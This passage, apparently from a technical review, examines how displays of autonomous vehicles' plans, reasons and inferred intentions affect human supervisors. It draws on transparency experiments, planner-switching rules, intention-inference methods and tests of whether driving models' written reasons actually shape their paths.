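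A rating is most useful to a supervisor if it points to something worth checking. If the display shows "Low confidence" beside B's route, the supervisor has to guess whether the doubt is about the wind, the battery or the bridge. "Bridge last seen standing 13:52" gives the supervisor a fact that somebody on the ground could confirm.

### RoboLeader and the time of a report

Information that makes a reason more precise can also make it harder to use. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested this with RoboLeader, a software agent that helped participants guide a simulated convoy of three vehicles. Participants also had to look for targets through the vehicles' cameras. At certain points RoboLeader recommended a different route, and some of its recommendations were wrong.

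Wright and colleagues varied how much reasoning each group saw. One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. Another also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the reason and how many hours old the report was. The researchers were looking for complacency, in the form of people accepting bad recommendations.

In one of the researchers' two experiments, participants had information only about events on their current route. Seeing RoboLeader's reasons made them less complacent, but adding the age of the report made them more complacent again, and their performance and trust calibration got worse. The researchers had predicted this pattern.

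A supervisor deciding about a flooded bridge would want to know how old a report is, but age alone can be ambiguous. An hour after a report of fog, the fog may have cleared or thickened, and the participants had no good way to find out. Some may have resolved the doubt by trusting RoboLeader. A report's age is easier to interpret with a guide to what it means, such as "Fog reported 1 hour ago; fog here usually clears in 30 minutes."

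In the other experiment, participants also had information about events on the alternate route. RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to complacency, although participants who saw the reasons reported less mental demand. Differences between individuals mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The ambiguous time of report still encouraged complacency.

The contrast suggests that reasons help most when they supply facts the supervisor lacks. If B's map already shows the fallen power line, the helicopter and both banks, "West bank closed: power line down" adds little. Different people took part in the two experiments, so comparisons between the experiments are weaker than comparisons within each one.

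All of the groups saw RoboLeader's proposed route. Like the IMPACT and Recommender studies, these experiments tested what to add to a plan.

### Watching a robot and being able to stop it

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. Its display uses small icons to show what the robot is doing, what it is prioritizing and how its actions will affect resources such as time and battery charge. Participants watched the robot through a video feed while looking out for threats around it, but didn't have to intervene.

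*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), which covers user tests of both this robot and IMPACT, reports that performance and trust calibration improved as transparency increased. The findings for the robot alone are more mixed. In one experiment reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, people understood the robot better and were better at predicting what would happen next. Other experiments in the review found no change in situation awareness, and adding the underlying factors behind each icon did not help. Eye-tracking in one experiment showed that people looked at the display longer when it contained more.

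Five of the 17 experiments in the review required people to supervise a machine and take over when necessary. The most realistic were by Skraaning and Jamieson, who tested licensed nuclear operators in three simulator experiments. In two of these, the displays showed the automation's activity next to the plant components it controlled. The operators reported less workload, detected more faults and responded to them faster.

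In the third, a software agent started up a whole plant, and separate screens showed its past, current and upcoming actions. This is close to a plan-intent display, and the operators were experts, but the screens did not improve their situation awareness or workload, and they detected fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may have struggled to watch the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate screens drew their attention away.

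A screen for B's plan could have the same effect if the flood map were on another monitor. The supervisor might follow every step of the plan and miss the helicopter. Drawing the planned route on the map would reduce that risk, because the supervisor could see both in one place.

Reading text also takes attention. In another experiment, participants supervised a simple robot that sent messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left." Longer messages added the expected outcome, that the turn would avoid a collision. This addition increased reported workload without improving situation awareness or performance. Most people can guess why a robot would turn away from an obstacle. A similar explanation might be more useful if B turned away from the bridge for no visible reason.

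### Experiments closer to showing intention

A few of the experiments in the review came closer to testing the display of intention. In two studies of drone supervision, operators could see the drones' past, present or projected flight paths and what the drones could and couldn't do. The operators' situation awareness improved and their workload fell. There was also some evidence that the operators started evasive manoeuvres sooner, and the case for plan-intent displays depends on this kind of early intervention.

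These studies still combined the flight path with other help. One message was a request for the operator to control the drone's altitude and speed while the drone followed its path. Any faster reactions may have come from seeing the path or from being told clearly who had to avoid the hazard. The second explanation would favour Lyons's model, because it covers how the team divides the work.

In another experiment, an automated wingman flew with a human pilot and dealt with enemy missile sites. People reported less mental workload when the wingman announced that it intended to support the pilot and correct the pilot's errors. Such an announcement can reassure people who don't know how the wingman plans to help. This reassurance could even be a disadvantage for a supervisor who may have to stop the wingman.

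### Navigators and automated collision avoidance

Ship navigators make better test participants than students for displays meant for remote ship supervisors. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted information from a system that steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, divides such information into layers covering what the system perceives, how it reasons, what it decides and what it plans to do.

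The navigators understood the situation better when the system showed more, and their workload did not increase. But they took longer to understand it when the display included the system's reasoning. For two ships several kilometres apart, a few more seconds may not matter. In the helicopter example, the supervisor could stop B with 25 seconds to spare, which would be enough time to read reasons that took 10 seconds, but not 30.

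The navigators were interpreting the system's information, which is only part of a supervisor's job. Better understanding should help them recognize a bad manoeuvre, but the experiment doesn't show how often they would have stopped one.

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested several layers of information with licensed navigators and nautical students in a simulator. The participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the participants tended to become passive in their decisions. Although a clear picture of the coming manoeuvre can make it easier to stop the ship in time, it can also make stopping seem unnecessary.

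Some of the explanation can come before the voyage. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for a simplified collision-avoidance task. Those who learned beforehand which attributes of the task the aid used were more likely to follow its advice and performed better. This gives some support to Miller's proposal to move explanations to quieter times, though participants learned how the aid worked in general rather than its plan for a particular ship.

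### Letting supervisors choose

Letting supervisors choose how much information they see is an obvious compromise if too much takes too long to read and too little hides mistakes. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with the Recommender, whose advice was now right on 80% of missions. They reasoned that people who asked for more information would probably read it more carefully than people who got it automatically.

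In their first experiment, 73 students chose low or high transparency before each of 50 missions. They also completed 100 missions on which the researchers set the level. When they had the choice, the students picked high transparency only 39% of the time, although it carried no penalty and added very little clutter to the screen. Twelve students never picked it, and four always did.

Students picked high transparency more often for missions that looked difficult. On a ten-point scale of difficulty, they had rated the missions where they picked high transparency 5.5 on average, compared with 3.9 for those where they picked low transparency. Risk made no significant difference. Students chose high transparency on 40% of high-risk missions, where a wrong answer took more from their bonus, and on 37% of low-risk ones.

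| | Low transparency | High transparency | Student's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice accepted | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Leaning towards acceptance (c) | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

Correct rejections did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The students reported more workload after the missions in which they had a choice.

In a second experiment, 88 other students started each mission with low transparency and could click to switch to high, which they did on 43% of missions. Having the choice again made them no more accurate than always seeing the full information, but this time it did not increase their workload. They trusted the Recommender more when they had the choice than when they had only low transparency.

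Choosing how much to show by a mission's difficulty is sensible, but it doesn't protect against errors on missions that look easy. The flight looks easy when the helicopter isn't on the screen, so a supervisor can't use its apparent difficulty to detect that B's planner has overlooked the helicopter. Barber and colleagues' warning about misplaced trust applies here too.

The option to request extra information may suit people who would otherwise have to read all of it. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants requested the extra information on 68% of trials. These participants decided faster and trusted the system more than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and they were about as accurate.

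The second Recommender experiment also suggests that people need practice with a fuller display. In the first 50 missions, students with high transparency did no better than those with low transparency. In the last 50, those with high transparency decided faster and were better at telling sound advice from bad. A professional who used the display every day might benefit more than these experiments suggest, or might stop reading it, and experiments that last an afternoon can't show which.

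### Why the results conflict

The table compares more information with less, except the row on choice, which compares a free choice with always seeing the full information. A dash means there is no separate result to compare.

| Experiment | Sound proposals accepted | Bad proposals rejected | Response time | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT, Mercado and colleagues | More | More | No longer | No higher | Higher |
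| IMPACT, later study by Stowers and colleagues | Better performance overall | — | — | No higher | Better calibrated |
| Several unmanned vehicles, Bhaskara and colleagues | — | Fewer | — | — | — |
| Recommender, six experiments pooled | More | No change | Shorter | Lower | Higher |
| Recommender, free choice | No change | No change | No change | Higher in one of two experiments | No change |
| RoboLeader, current route known | — | More with reasons, but fewer again with report times | — | — | Worse calibrated with report times |
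| RoboLeader, both routes known | — | Little change with reasons | — | Less mental demand | No change |
| Ship collision avoidance, 34 navigators | — | — | Longer when reasoning was shown | No higher | — |

Fears of higher workload look exaggerated. Workload rose in only two of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review, and it fell in the pooled Recommender results. But the tasks were mostly short, with one main job. The nuclear operators' difficulty in following both the plant and the agent is a better guide to what could happen when a supervisor watches several vehicles.

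The experiments disagree most about rejecting bad proposals, and a likely reason is how often the machine was wrong. IMPACT's software failed on 37.5% of missions, while the Recommender usually failed on 20% or 25%. People who see errors more often have more reason to read the explanation closely. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Gegoff and colleagues varied reliability directly. High transparency helped people reject bad advice from a less reliable Recommender, but it did not stop them from accepting bad advice from a more reliable one.

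This is discouraging for real vehicles, which ought to be wrong far less often than either system. If B's plans were sound 99 times out of 100, the supervisor would get little practice in rejecting bad ones and would have good reason to expect the next one to be sound. The experiments don't show how well people would catch such rare errors, because at that rate a study with 50 missions per person would contain only one bad plan for every two people.

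The type of error probably matters too. In the IMPACT experiment, the software lacked information that the participant had, so a clear explanation could reveal the gap. The Recommender missed or miscalculated something in its own data, and the graphs on its display repeated the mistake. Showing reasons is more useful for catching a plan made without a commander's orders than one based on a faulty sensor, because the sensor's false reading may appear in the plan, the reason and the prediction.

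Researchers also differ in how they measure situation awareness. Some stop a simulation and ask factual questions, while others ask people to rate their own awareness. One experiment in the 2022 review used both methods and found an improvement only with the factual questions. People's ratings may reflect their confidence, which is a poor guide to whether they know where a drone is going.

Few participants were trained supervisors. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used students or other people from outside the field, as did the later Recommender experiments. Professional experience can also reduce checking. When airline pilots reviewed diversions proposed by a flight planner, they verified the proposals less as transparency increased. They may have found everything they needed on the screen or simply trusted the software.

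None of the experiments with IMPACT, the Recommender or RoboLeader had a group that did not see the proposed plan. To isolate the value of showing intention, researchers would need to show one group each vehicle's position, status and goal, and show another group the same screen with the committed next steps added. Both groups would supervise vehicles that sometimes committed to a bad plan, and the main result would be how many bad plans each group stopped in time. Perelman and colleagues' route study and Feary and colleagues' test of a new cockpit display come closer to this comparison, but both measured how well people predicted what the machine would do, not whether they stopped it.

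## Vehicles whose intentions are unstable or learned

Drone B's software stores its plan to inspect the bridge, so a display can show it. Many vehicles keep no such record. Some compute a new path many times a second and discard the old one. Others run a neural network that learned to drive from recordings and contains nothing labelled as a plan. A display for these vehicles has to get its information another way, and the supervisor needs to know how it was obtained.

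### Receding-horizon planning

In receding-horizon planning, a vehicle computes a short trajectory, follows the first part, then computes a new one from its new position. The horizon is how far ahead the trajectory extends, and it moves forward with the vehicle. The method suits crowded places, where a long plan would soon be out of date.

De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024) used the method in *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* to steer a small wheeled robot among pedestrians. Each planned trajectory covers six seconds, but the robot computes a new one every 0.05 seconds, so it carries out less than 1% of each trajectory before replacing it.

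Other planners work more slowly and choose between whole manoeuvres. *MPDM*, by Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues, describes a self-driving car from 2015 that chose among policies such as "stay in lane" and "change lane to the left". About once a second, it simulated ten seconds of traffic under each policy and picked the one with the best score. The scoring included a fixed penalty to break ties between policies, but the paper lists no penalty for switching policies. The car could therefore start to change lane and abandon the manoeuvre a second later.

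Bratman considered resistance to reconsideration essential to an intention. Neither planner has it, because each cycle reopens the choice. A drone can still have a stable intention at a higher level, since its mission software may hold "inspect bridge 14:20" for hours while its path planner runs twenty times a second. The instability matters to supervisors when it affects something they are relying on, such as which side of a hill the drone will pass.

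### A path that flips

Suppose drone B's path planner works like de Groot and colleagues' and B is approaching the hill from the south. It can pass to the west or east. The planner gives each route a score that combines time, battery charge and risk, where lower is better, and the two scores are nearly equal. Small errors in B's measurements of the wind and its own position make the scores fluctuate. The figures below are invented.

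| Update | Cost of west route | Cost of east route | Cheaper route | Route with a discount of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 | West | West |
| 2 | 101 | 99 | East | West |
| 3 | 99 | 101 | West | West |
| 4 | 102 | 100 | East | West |

If B always takes whichever route its planner rates better, the line on the supervisor's map jumps across the hill at every update. At twenty updates a second, all four rows take a fifth of a second, and the supervisor sees a flickering pair of lines. Each update is accurate, but the supervisor can't use the display to decide where to send drone A.

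The flipping can also damage the vehicle. De Groot and colleagues warn that frequent switching can lead to collisions even if the robot always picks the route its planner rates best at that moment. For example, a drone that keeps switching between routes around a hill may fly straight towards it.

The last column shows their remedy. The planner multiplies the cost of the route it chose last time by a constant c between 0 and 1, and then picks the lowest result:

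choose the route i with the smallest wᵢJᵢ, where wᵢ = c for the previous route and wᵢ = 1 for the others

Jᵢ is the cost of route i. Suppose the west route costs 100 and c = 0.75. At the first update after B chooses the west route, its cost counts as 75. B would switch only if the east route cost less than 75, so the small errors no longer matter. "Route" here means any path on the same side of the obstacle, and B can still adjust its path at every update.

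This makes B slower to respond when the west route really does get worse. Suppose a helicopter moves towards the west side, so that the cost of the west route climbs from 100 by 2 units a second while the east route stays at 100. Without a discount, B switches almost at once. With one, B waits until c times the west cost exceeds the east cost. If both routes start at cost J and the current one gets worse by r units a second, the delay is

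delay = J(1/c − 1) / r

| Discount c | West cost at which B switches | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | Just over 100 | None |
| 0.9 | 111 | 5.6 s |
| 0.75 | 133 | 16.7 s |
| 0 | Never, while a west route exists | No switch |

At 15 metres a second, B flies 250 metres during the 16.7-second delay and may pass the last point from which it could go east. But the delay is shorter when the danger grows faster. If the cost of the west route rose by 20 units a second, B would switch after 1.7 seconds. De Groot and colleagues also give a route an infinite cost when the planner can't find a workable path along it, so the planner drops a blocked route immediately.

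In their simulations, both extremes did badly. The robot took longer to get through the crowd with c = 0, while with c = 1 it was indecisive and its planner more often failed to find a workable path. They chose c = 0.75. They also had people walk around a real robot in a laboratory without telling them which planner was running. The participants unanimously preferred the two planners that compared several routes, and generally described them as safer and more predictable. But those planners differed from the others in more than the discount, and the participants were watching the robot rather than a screen.

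A robot should sometimes change the side on which it passes an obstacle. *Online Motion Planning Over Multiple Homotopy Classes with Gaussian Process Inference* (2019) gives the example of an obstacle that moves towards a robot's path until only the other side is safe. A robot that could not switch would have to squeeze past or collide. *SHINE* (2024) uses a similar weight for robots in crowds, to make switching less frequent without ruling it out.

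The discount works as a commitment rule, and the supervisor should be able to see it. A line reading "West of hill; switches if east becomes 25% cheaper" would explain why B was keeping to a route that its planner now rated worse.

*PLGRIM* (2021), on robots that explore unknown places, describes another remedy that may suit a display better. Each new plan keeps the first part of the old one, and the planner sets how long that part is. Keeping more of the old plan makes the robot move more smoothly but leaves it less able to respond to a new hazard. A map could show the kept part as a solid line and the rest as a faint one, so the supervisor could see how much of the path was settled.

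While B keeps switching between routes, it would be more accurate to show both on the map with the words "West or east of hill: undecided". The supervisor would then know not to rely on either, and could settle the matter by ordering one of them. Steadying the display without changing the planner, for example by hiding any change that lasts less than three seconds, would make the map look steady while B kept switching, and the map could show the west route when B had just turned east.

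### Steadier paths from learned planners

Neural networks that plan a car's path from its camera images can waver in the same way. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) describes a network, MomAD, that favours new candidate paths close to its past path. Closeness is measured by the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point on one path lies from the nearest point on the other. The paper also introduces a measure, in metres, of how inconsistent a planner's predicted paths are over time.

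Later networks have improved on it slightly. *MomADv2* (2026) reports an average error 6.6% lower than MomAD's. *ActWorld-JEPA* (November 2026) reports 1.04 metres at 4 seconds ahead, 1.31 at 5 and 1.60 at 6. The last figure is only a centimetre better than MomAD's, so the gain almost disappears at the longest range, where a supervisor would benefit most from a steady prediction.

An average can also hide the changes that matter. If a path shifted by 1 metre at 95 updates and jumped by 10 metres at the other 5, a supervisor would see five sudden changes of route. The average shift would be only 1.45 metres, which looks like a small wobble within a lane. And a network could score very well by predicting the same bad path every time.

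### Inferring intentions from behaviour

A steady path covers only the next few seconds and has no stated purpose. Researchers can infer a learned driver's intentions from its actions. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without looking inside the driving software.

They started with 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, at two frames a second. For each frame, their program describes the car's situation using eleven features, such as its speed, its position in the lane and whether a pedestrian is ahead. It also labels the car's action, such as "brake" or "turn left". The program then builds a graph in which each node is a situation and each link shows how often an action in one situation led to another situation.

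Next, the researchers listed desires the car might have. Each desire consists of a set of situations and the actions that would satisfy it in those situations. For instance, the desire to let a pedestrian cross applies when the car is moving and a crosswalk and a pedestrian are ahead, and the car satisfies it by braking or stopping. The list also includes unsafe desires, such as ignoring a stop sign.

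The program can then calculate an intention value for each desire d in each situation s:

I_d(s) = the total probability of all paths through the graph that start at s and end with d satisfied

Suppose somebody had built such a graph from drone B's past flights. After passing the weir, B went on to the bridge 80% of the time, and once there it took photographs 90% of the time. The intention value for photographing the bridge would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

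Montese and colleagues attribute an intention to the car when the intention's value reaches a commitment threshold, which they set at 0.5. At that threshold, they could attribute at least one intention 75.7% of the time, and the car then satisfied the desire with a probability of 92.0%. A supervisor's screen based on the graph would therefore have been blank about a quarter of the time. A higher threshold would make the attributed intentions more reliable but leave the screen blank more often.

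Most of the driving was simple lane keeping, so the overall figures look better than those for rarer, more important intentions. The car showed an intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk only 1.0% of the time, and it followed through in 83.6% of those cases. The remaining cases may have been harmless, since the car could have been steering around someone outside its lane. But a supervisor who believed a display reading "stopping for pedestrian" would have been wrong about one time in six.

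An intention value is a forecast of what the car will do, based on what it did in similar situations. The threshold, despite its name, therefore does not commit the car to anything. The calculation does not show whether the car would resist changing its plan, or what would make it change.

### The car that braked

Such an inference can fail quickly, as one of the recorded drives shows. The car had joined a main road and was changing lanes. At frame 14 it was travelling fast, with something ahead of it but no pedestrians or road signs nearby, and the intention value for keeping its lane was 0.993.

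Three seconds later, at frame 20, another car had cut in without signalling, and the first car was almost stationary on a lane divider. Its intention value for lane keeping had fallen below 0.5, and its strongest intention, at 0.589, was to change lane to the right. The graph's plan for doing so was to accelerate while turning right, but the car braked.

When the researchers queried the program about why the car would brake, it gave the reason that braking furthered a lane change to the left. The evidence was a 20% chance of raising the intention value for that lane change by an expected 0.008. Accelerating to the right had the same chance of raising the value for a right lane change by 0.411. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car was really braking to avoid an obstacle, but their list of desires did not include avoiding obstacles.

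A graph of this kind can therefore give the wrong purpose for a sensible action if nobody thought to list the right one. The error also came at a critical moment. A supervisor would have read that the car was about to accelerate when it was stopping to avoid a crash. The value of 0.993 did not reflect this risk, because it summarized ordinary driving in which nobody cut in.

On the same drive, the car began moving left earlier than the inferred intentions indicated, and the researchers traced the discrepancy to a lane divider missing from the map. They recommend the method partly for finding such gaps. It seems better suited to that than to a live display, at least until somebody tests it with supervisors. Montese and colleagues plan a study with users but have not yet reported one.

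### The intention quotient

A high probability of reaching a place may mean only that the vehicle had no alternative. Once drone B is in the narrow cutting and can't turn round, it will almost certainly come out near the east bank, whatever its goal. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), deals with this by comparing what the vehicle did with the best and worst that any vehicle could have done in its place.

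The method needs a model of the surroundings that gives the probability of each result of each action. For a possible goal, a program computes three probabilities of reaching it from the vehicle's current state. P_max is the probability for a vehicle doing everything it can to get there, P_min is for one doing everything it can to avoid it, and P is for the actual vehicle. Then

agency = P_max − P_min

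intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

A quotient near 1 is evidence that the vehicle is trying to reach the goal. Agency shows how much weight that evidence deserves. In this invented example, the goal is the east bank:

| Where B is | P_min | P | P_max | Agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the weir | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| In the cutting | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

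B is more likely to reach the bank from the cutting, so a policy graph would give the cutting the higher intention value. But B's behaviour at the weir is far better evidence that it is trying to reach the bank.

Cano Córdoba also uses two thresholds to define commitment. A vehicle is committed to a goal along a recorded sequence of states if, from some point onwards, its quotient stays at or above a high threshold, δ_I, whenever the outcome is open. The outcome is open while P_max is above a small threshold, δ_B, and P_min is below 1 − δ_B. A committed vehicle may therefore give up once success is very unlikely, or turn to something else once success is nearly certain.

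This resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, with measured probabilities in place of the agent's beliefs. But the definition doesn't specify how early the "some point" must come. If a record ends at the goal, the outcome is settled in the final state, so the condition automatically holds there. Under a literal reading, a drone that drifted to the bridge by accident would count as committed. Anyone using the definition would have to require a high quotient over a longer part of the record.

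The thesis tests the quotient on a simulated car that Cano Córdoba had programmed to hit a pedestrian if it got the chance. The car did so on a wet road, with a parked truck blocking the view. In the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 but the average agency was only 0.18, too low to support a conclusion. The program therefore ran variations, such as a drier road or no truck, in which the car had more control over the result. With 21 versions of the scene, the quotient reached 0.84 and the average agency 0.50, enough to meet the thresholds he had set for evidence of intent.

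He then compared three drivers. The one designed to hit the pedestrian scored 0.86, a cautious one scored 0.14, and a reckless one that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53. The reckless driver's intention remained unclear even after 100 versions of the scene. These results match how he had designed the drivers, but he had not checked whether people would judge their intentions the same way.

The method is meant for investigating accidents and would be hard to use on a live display, because the 21 versions took about five minutes to analyse even in a simple model of one car and one pedestrian. It also can't detect what information a vehicle is acting on. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car whose camera misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80. The car would seem to be speeding on purpose, although it was following the limit it had read. A supervisor who thought the speeding was deliberate would look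 for a fault in the wrong part of the car.

### Driving models that write their reasons

Some learned driving systems produce a written reason together with a trajectory. Developers build them by training language models to generate a path as well as text. A drone of this kind might display, "Helicopter to the east, so passing west of the hill." The sentence is easy to read and seems to make up for the missing plan record.

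Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes a short explanation of why the scene calls for the next manoeuvre. A separate component turns the model's output into a trajectory. Nvidia trained the model partly by rewarding agreement between the explanation and the trajectory, and reports that this improved its measure of consistency by 37%.

Consistency means that the text matches the motion. If the model outputs "slowing for a cyclist", the car slows. That is useful to a supervisor, but it doesn't establish that the car slowed because of the cyclist. The model generates both the text and the trajectory from the same camera images, so they could agree even if neither affected the other. For example, the car might have slowed because of a shadow, while the text gave the cyclist as a plausible reason.

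To find out whether the text affects the motion, researchers have to change or remove the text. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports such a test on driving models trained to write out their reasoning before they plan. Removing the written reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route made them much worse. The paper concludes that in these models the reasoning was probably a by-product of training and had little influence on the plan.

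The result may not hold for every model, and an average score could miss a few scenes in which the text was decisive. A more direct test for drone B would be to change "helicopter to the east" to "helicopter to the west" before the model produced its path. If B still passed west of the hill, the sentence did not determine which side it chose. If B changed sides, the sentence had some influence, but factors that the sentence left out might also have affected the path.

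Until a particular model passes such tests, a supervisor should treat its written reasons as suggestions about what to check. "Helicopter to the east" is worth confirming by radio, but it is weak evidence that B will return to the east side once the helicopter leaves.

### What each kind of display supports

The same words on a screen can come from very different places. Suppose the display reads "Passing west of hill".

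| Where the words come from | What the supervisor may believe | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's current path | B's controls are following a path to the west now | Whether the next update will change it, unless the display also gives the switching rule |
| An inference from past behaviour | B has usually gone west in situations that looked like this | Whether something unusual is happening, and whether the list of possible purposes includes the real one |
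| Text from a driving model | The model produced this sentence with its path | Whether the path agrees with the sentence, and whether the stated reason had any effect |

A display could mark the difference with a word or two, such as "planned", "usually" or "model's account". It could also compare the sources and alert the supervisor when they conflict, for example when the text gives the direction as west but the path goes east. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the path and the text may come from the same mistaken view of the scene.

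### Intentions that bind the vehicle

All these methods try to describe what the vehicle will do without constraining it. A designer can instead choose the description first and make the vehicle follow it. In *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Mahajan and Zhang (2023) tested this idea on two simulated cars, one on a highway and one trying to merge from a ramp.

The highway car had five possible actions: carry on, change lane left, change lane right, speed up and slow down. Its intention was a set of these actions, which it had to keep to for the whole run. The set always included "carry on" and at most one other action. The car was already in the rightmost lane and could not change lane right, so there were four possible intentions. If the set included a second action, the car had to take it at one of three positions along the road, chosen at random.

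The joining car learned to merge by trial and error. It received the highway car's intention in one version of the experiment but not in the other. The highway car kept to its intention in both. Mahajan and Zhang trained the joining car five times for each version, with different random starting values, and scored it on speed, safe gaps and a prompt merge. The table gives the results for the latest of the three positions.

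| What the highway car did | Average score, intention shared | Average score, not shared | Trainings that failed to produce crash-free driving, not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried on | 2.73 | 1.42 | 1 of 5 |
| Changed lane left | 3.48 | 2.70 | 0 of 5 |
| Sped up | 2.77 | 2.59 | 0 of 5 |
| Slowed down | 2.74 | −0.12 | 2 of 5 |

With the intention shared, all five training runs led to crash-free driving in every case. The largest gain came when the highway car slowed down. A joining car that received this intention in advance merged in front at full speed, while one that didn't had to brake and merge behind the slow car.

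The joining car had information about which actions were possible, but not exactly where the other car would act. That is encouraging for supervisors of vehicles that replan constantly. B's planner could compute twenty paths a second, all west of the hill, and the line "Staying west of hill until 14:14" would remain true. The supervisor could send drone A to the east side without following each new path.

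A binding intention can also be a range. *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as limits on a vehicle's motion over a set time. In the paper's example, a car will stay in the leftmost lane for 8 seconds at between 29 and 32 metres a second, so another driver knows that it will travel between 232 and 256 metres over those 8 seconds. On a test track, human drivers who received such information through a warning system merged more efficiently and still safely.

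The driver study is better evidence about people than the simulation, in which software received the intention. But the drivers had only one merge to make, and neither study involved a supervisor watching several vehicles. Mahajan and Zhang's simulation also had few training runs, and the cars always started in the same arrangement.

Binding a vehicle to a set of actions may rule out one that it suddenly needs. For example, a highway car restricted to carrying on or speeding up can't brake for a child in the road. Any real vehicle would need an exception for emergencies, narrow enough to keep the commitment meaningful. A vehicle with a learned driving policy would also need separate software to block actions outside the permitted set, since nothing guarantees that its network will stay within it.

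For drone B, the screen might then read, "Staying west of hill until 14:14, except to avoid a collision." The supervisor can rely on that line as far as engineers have tested the software that enforces it. If the helicopter turns towards the west side at 14:12, the exception will let B leave the route, so the supervisor should already have kept drone A clear of where B would go.
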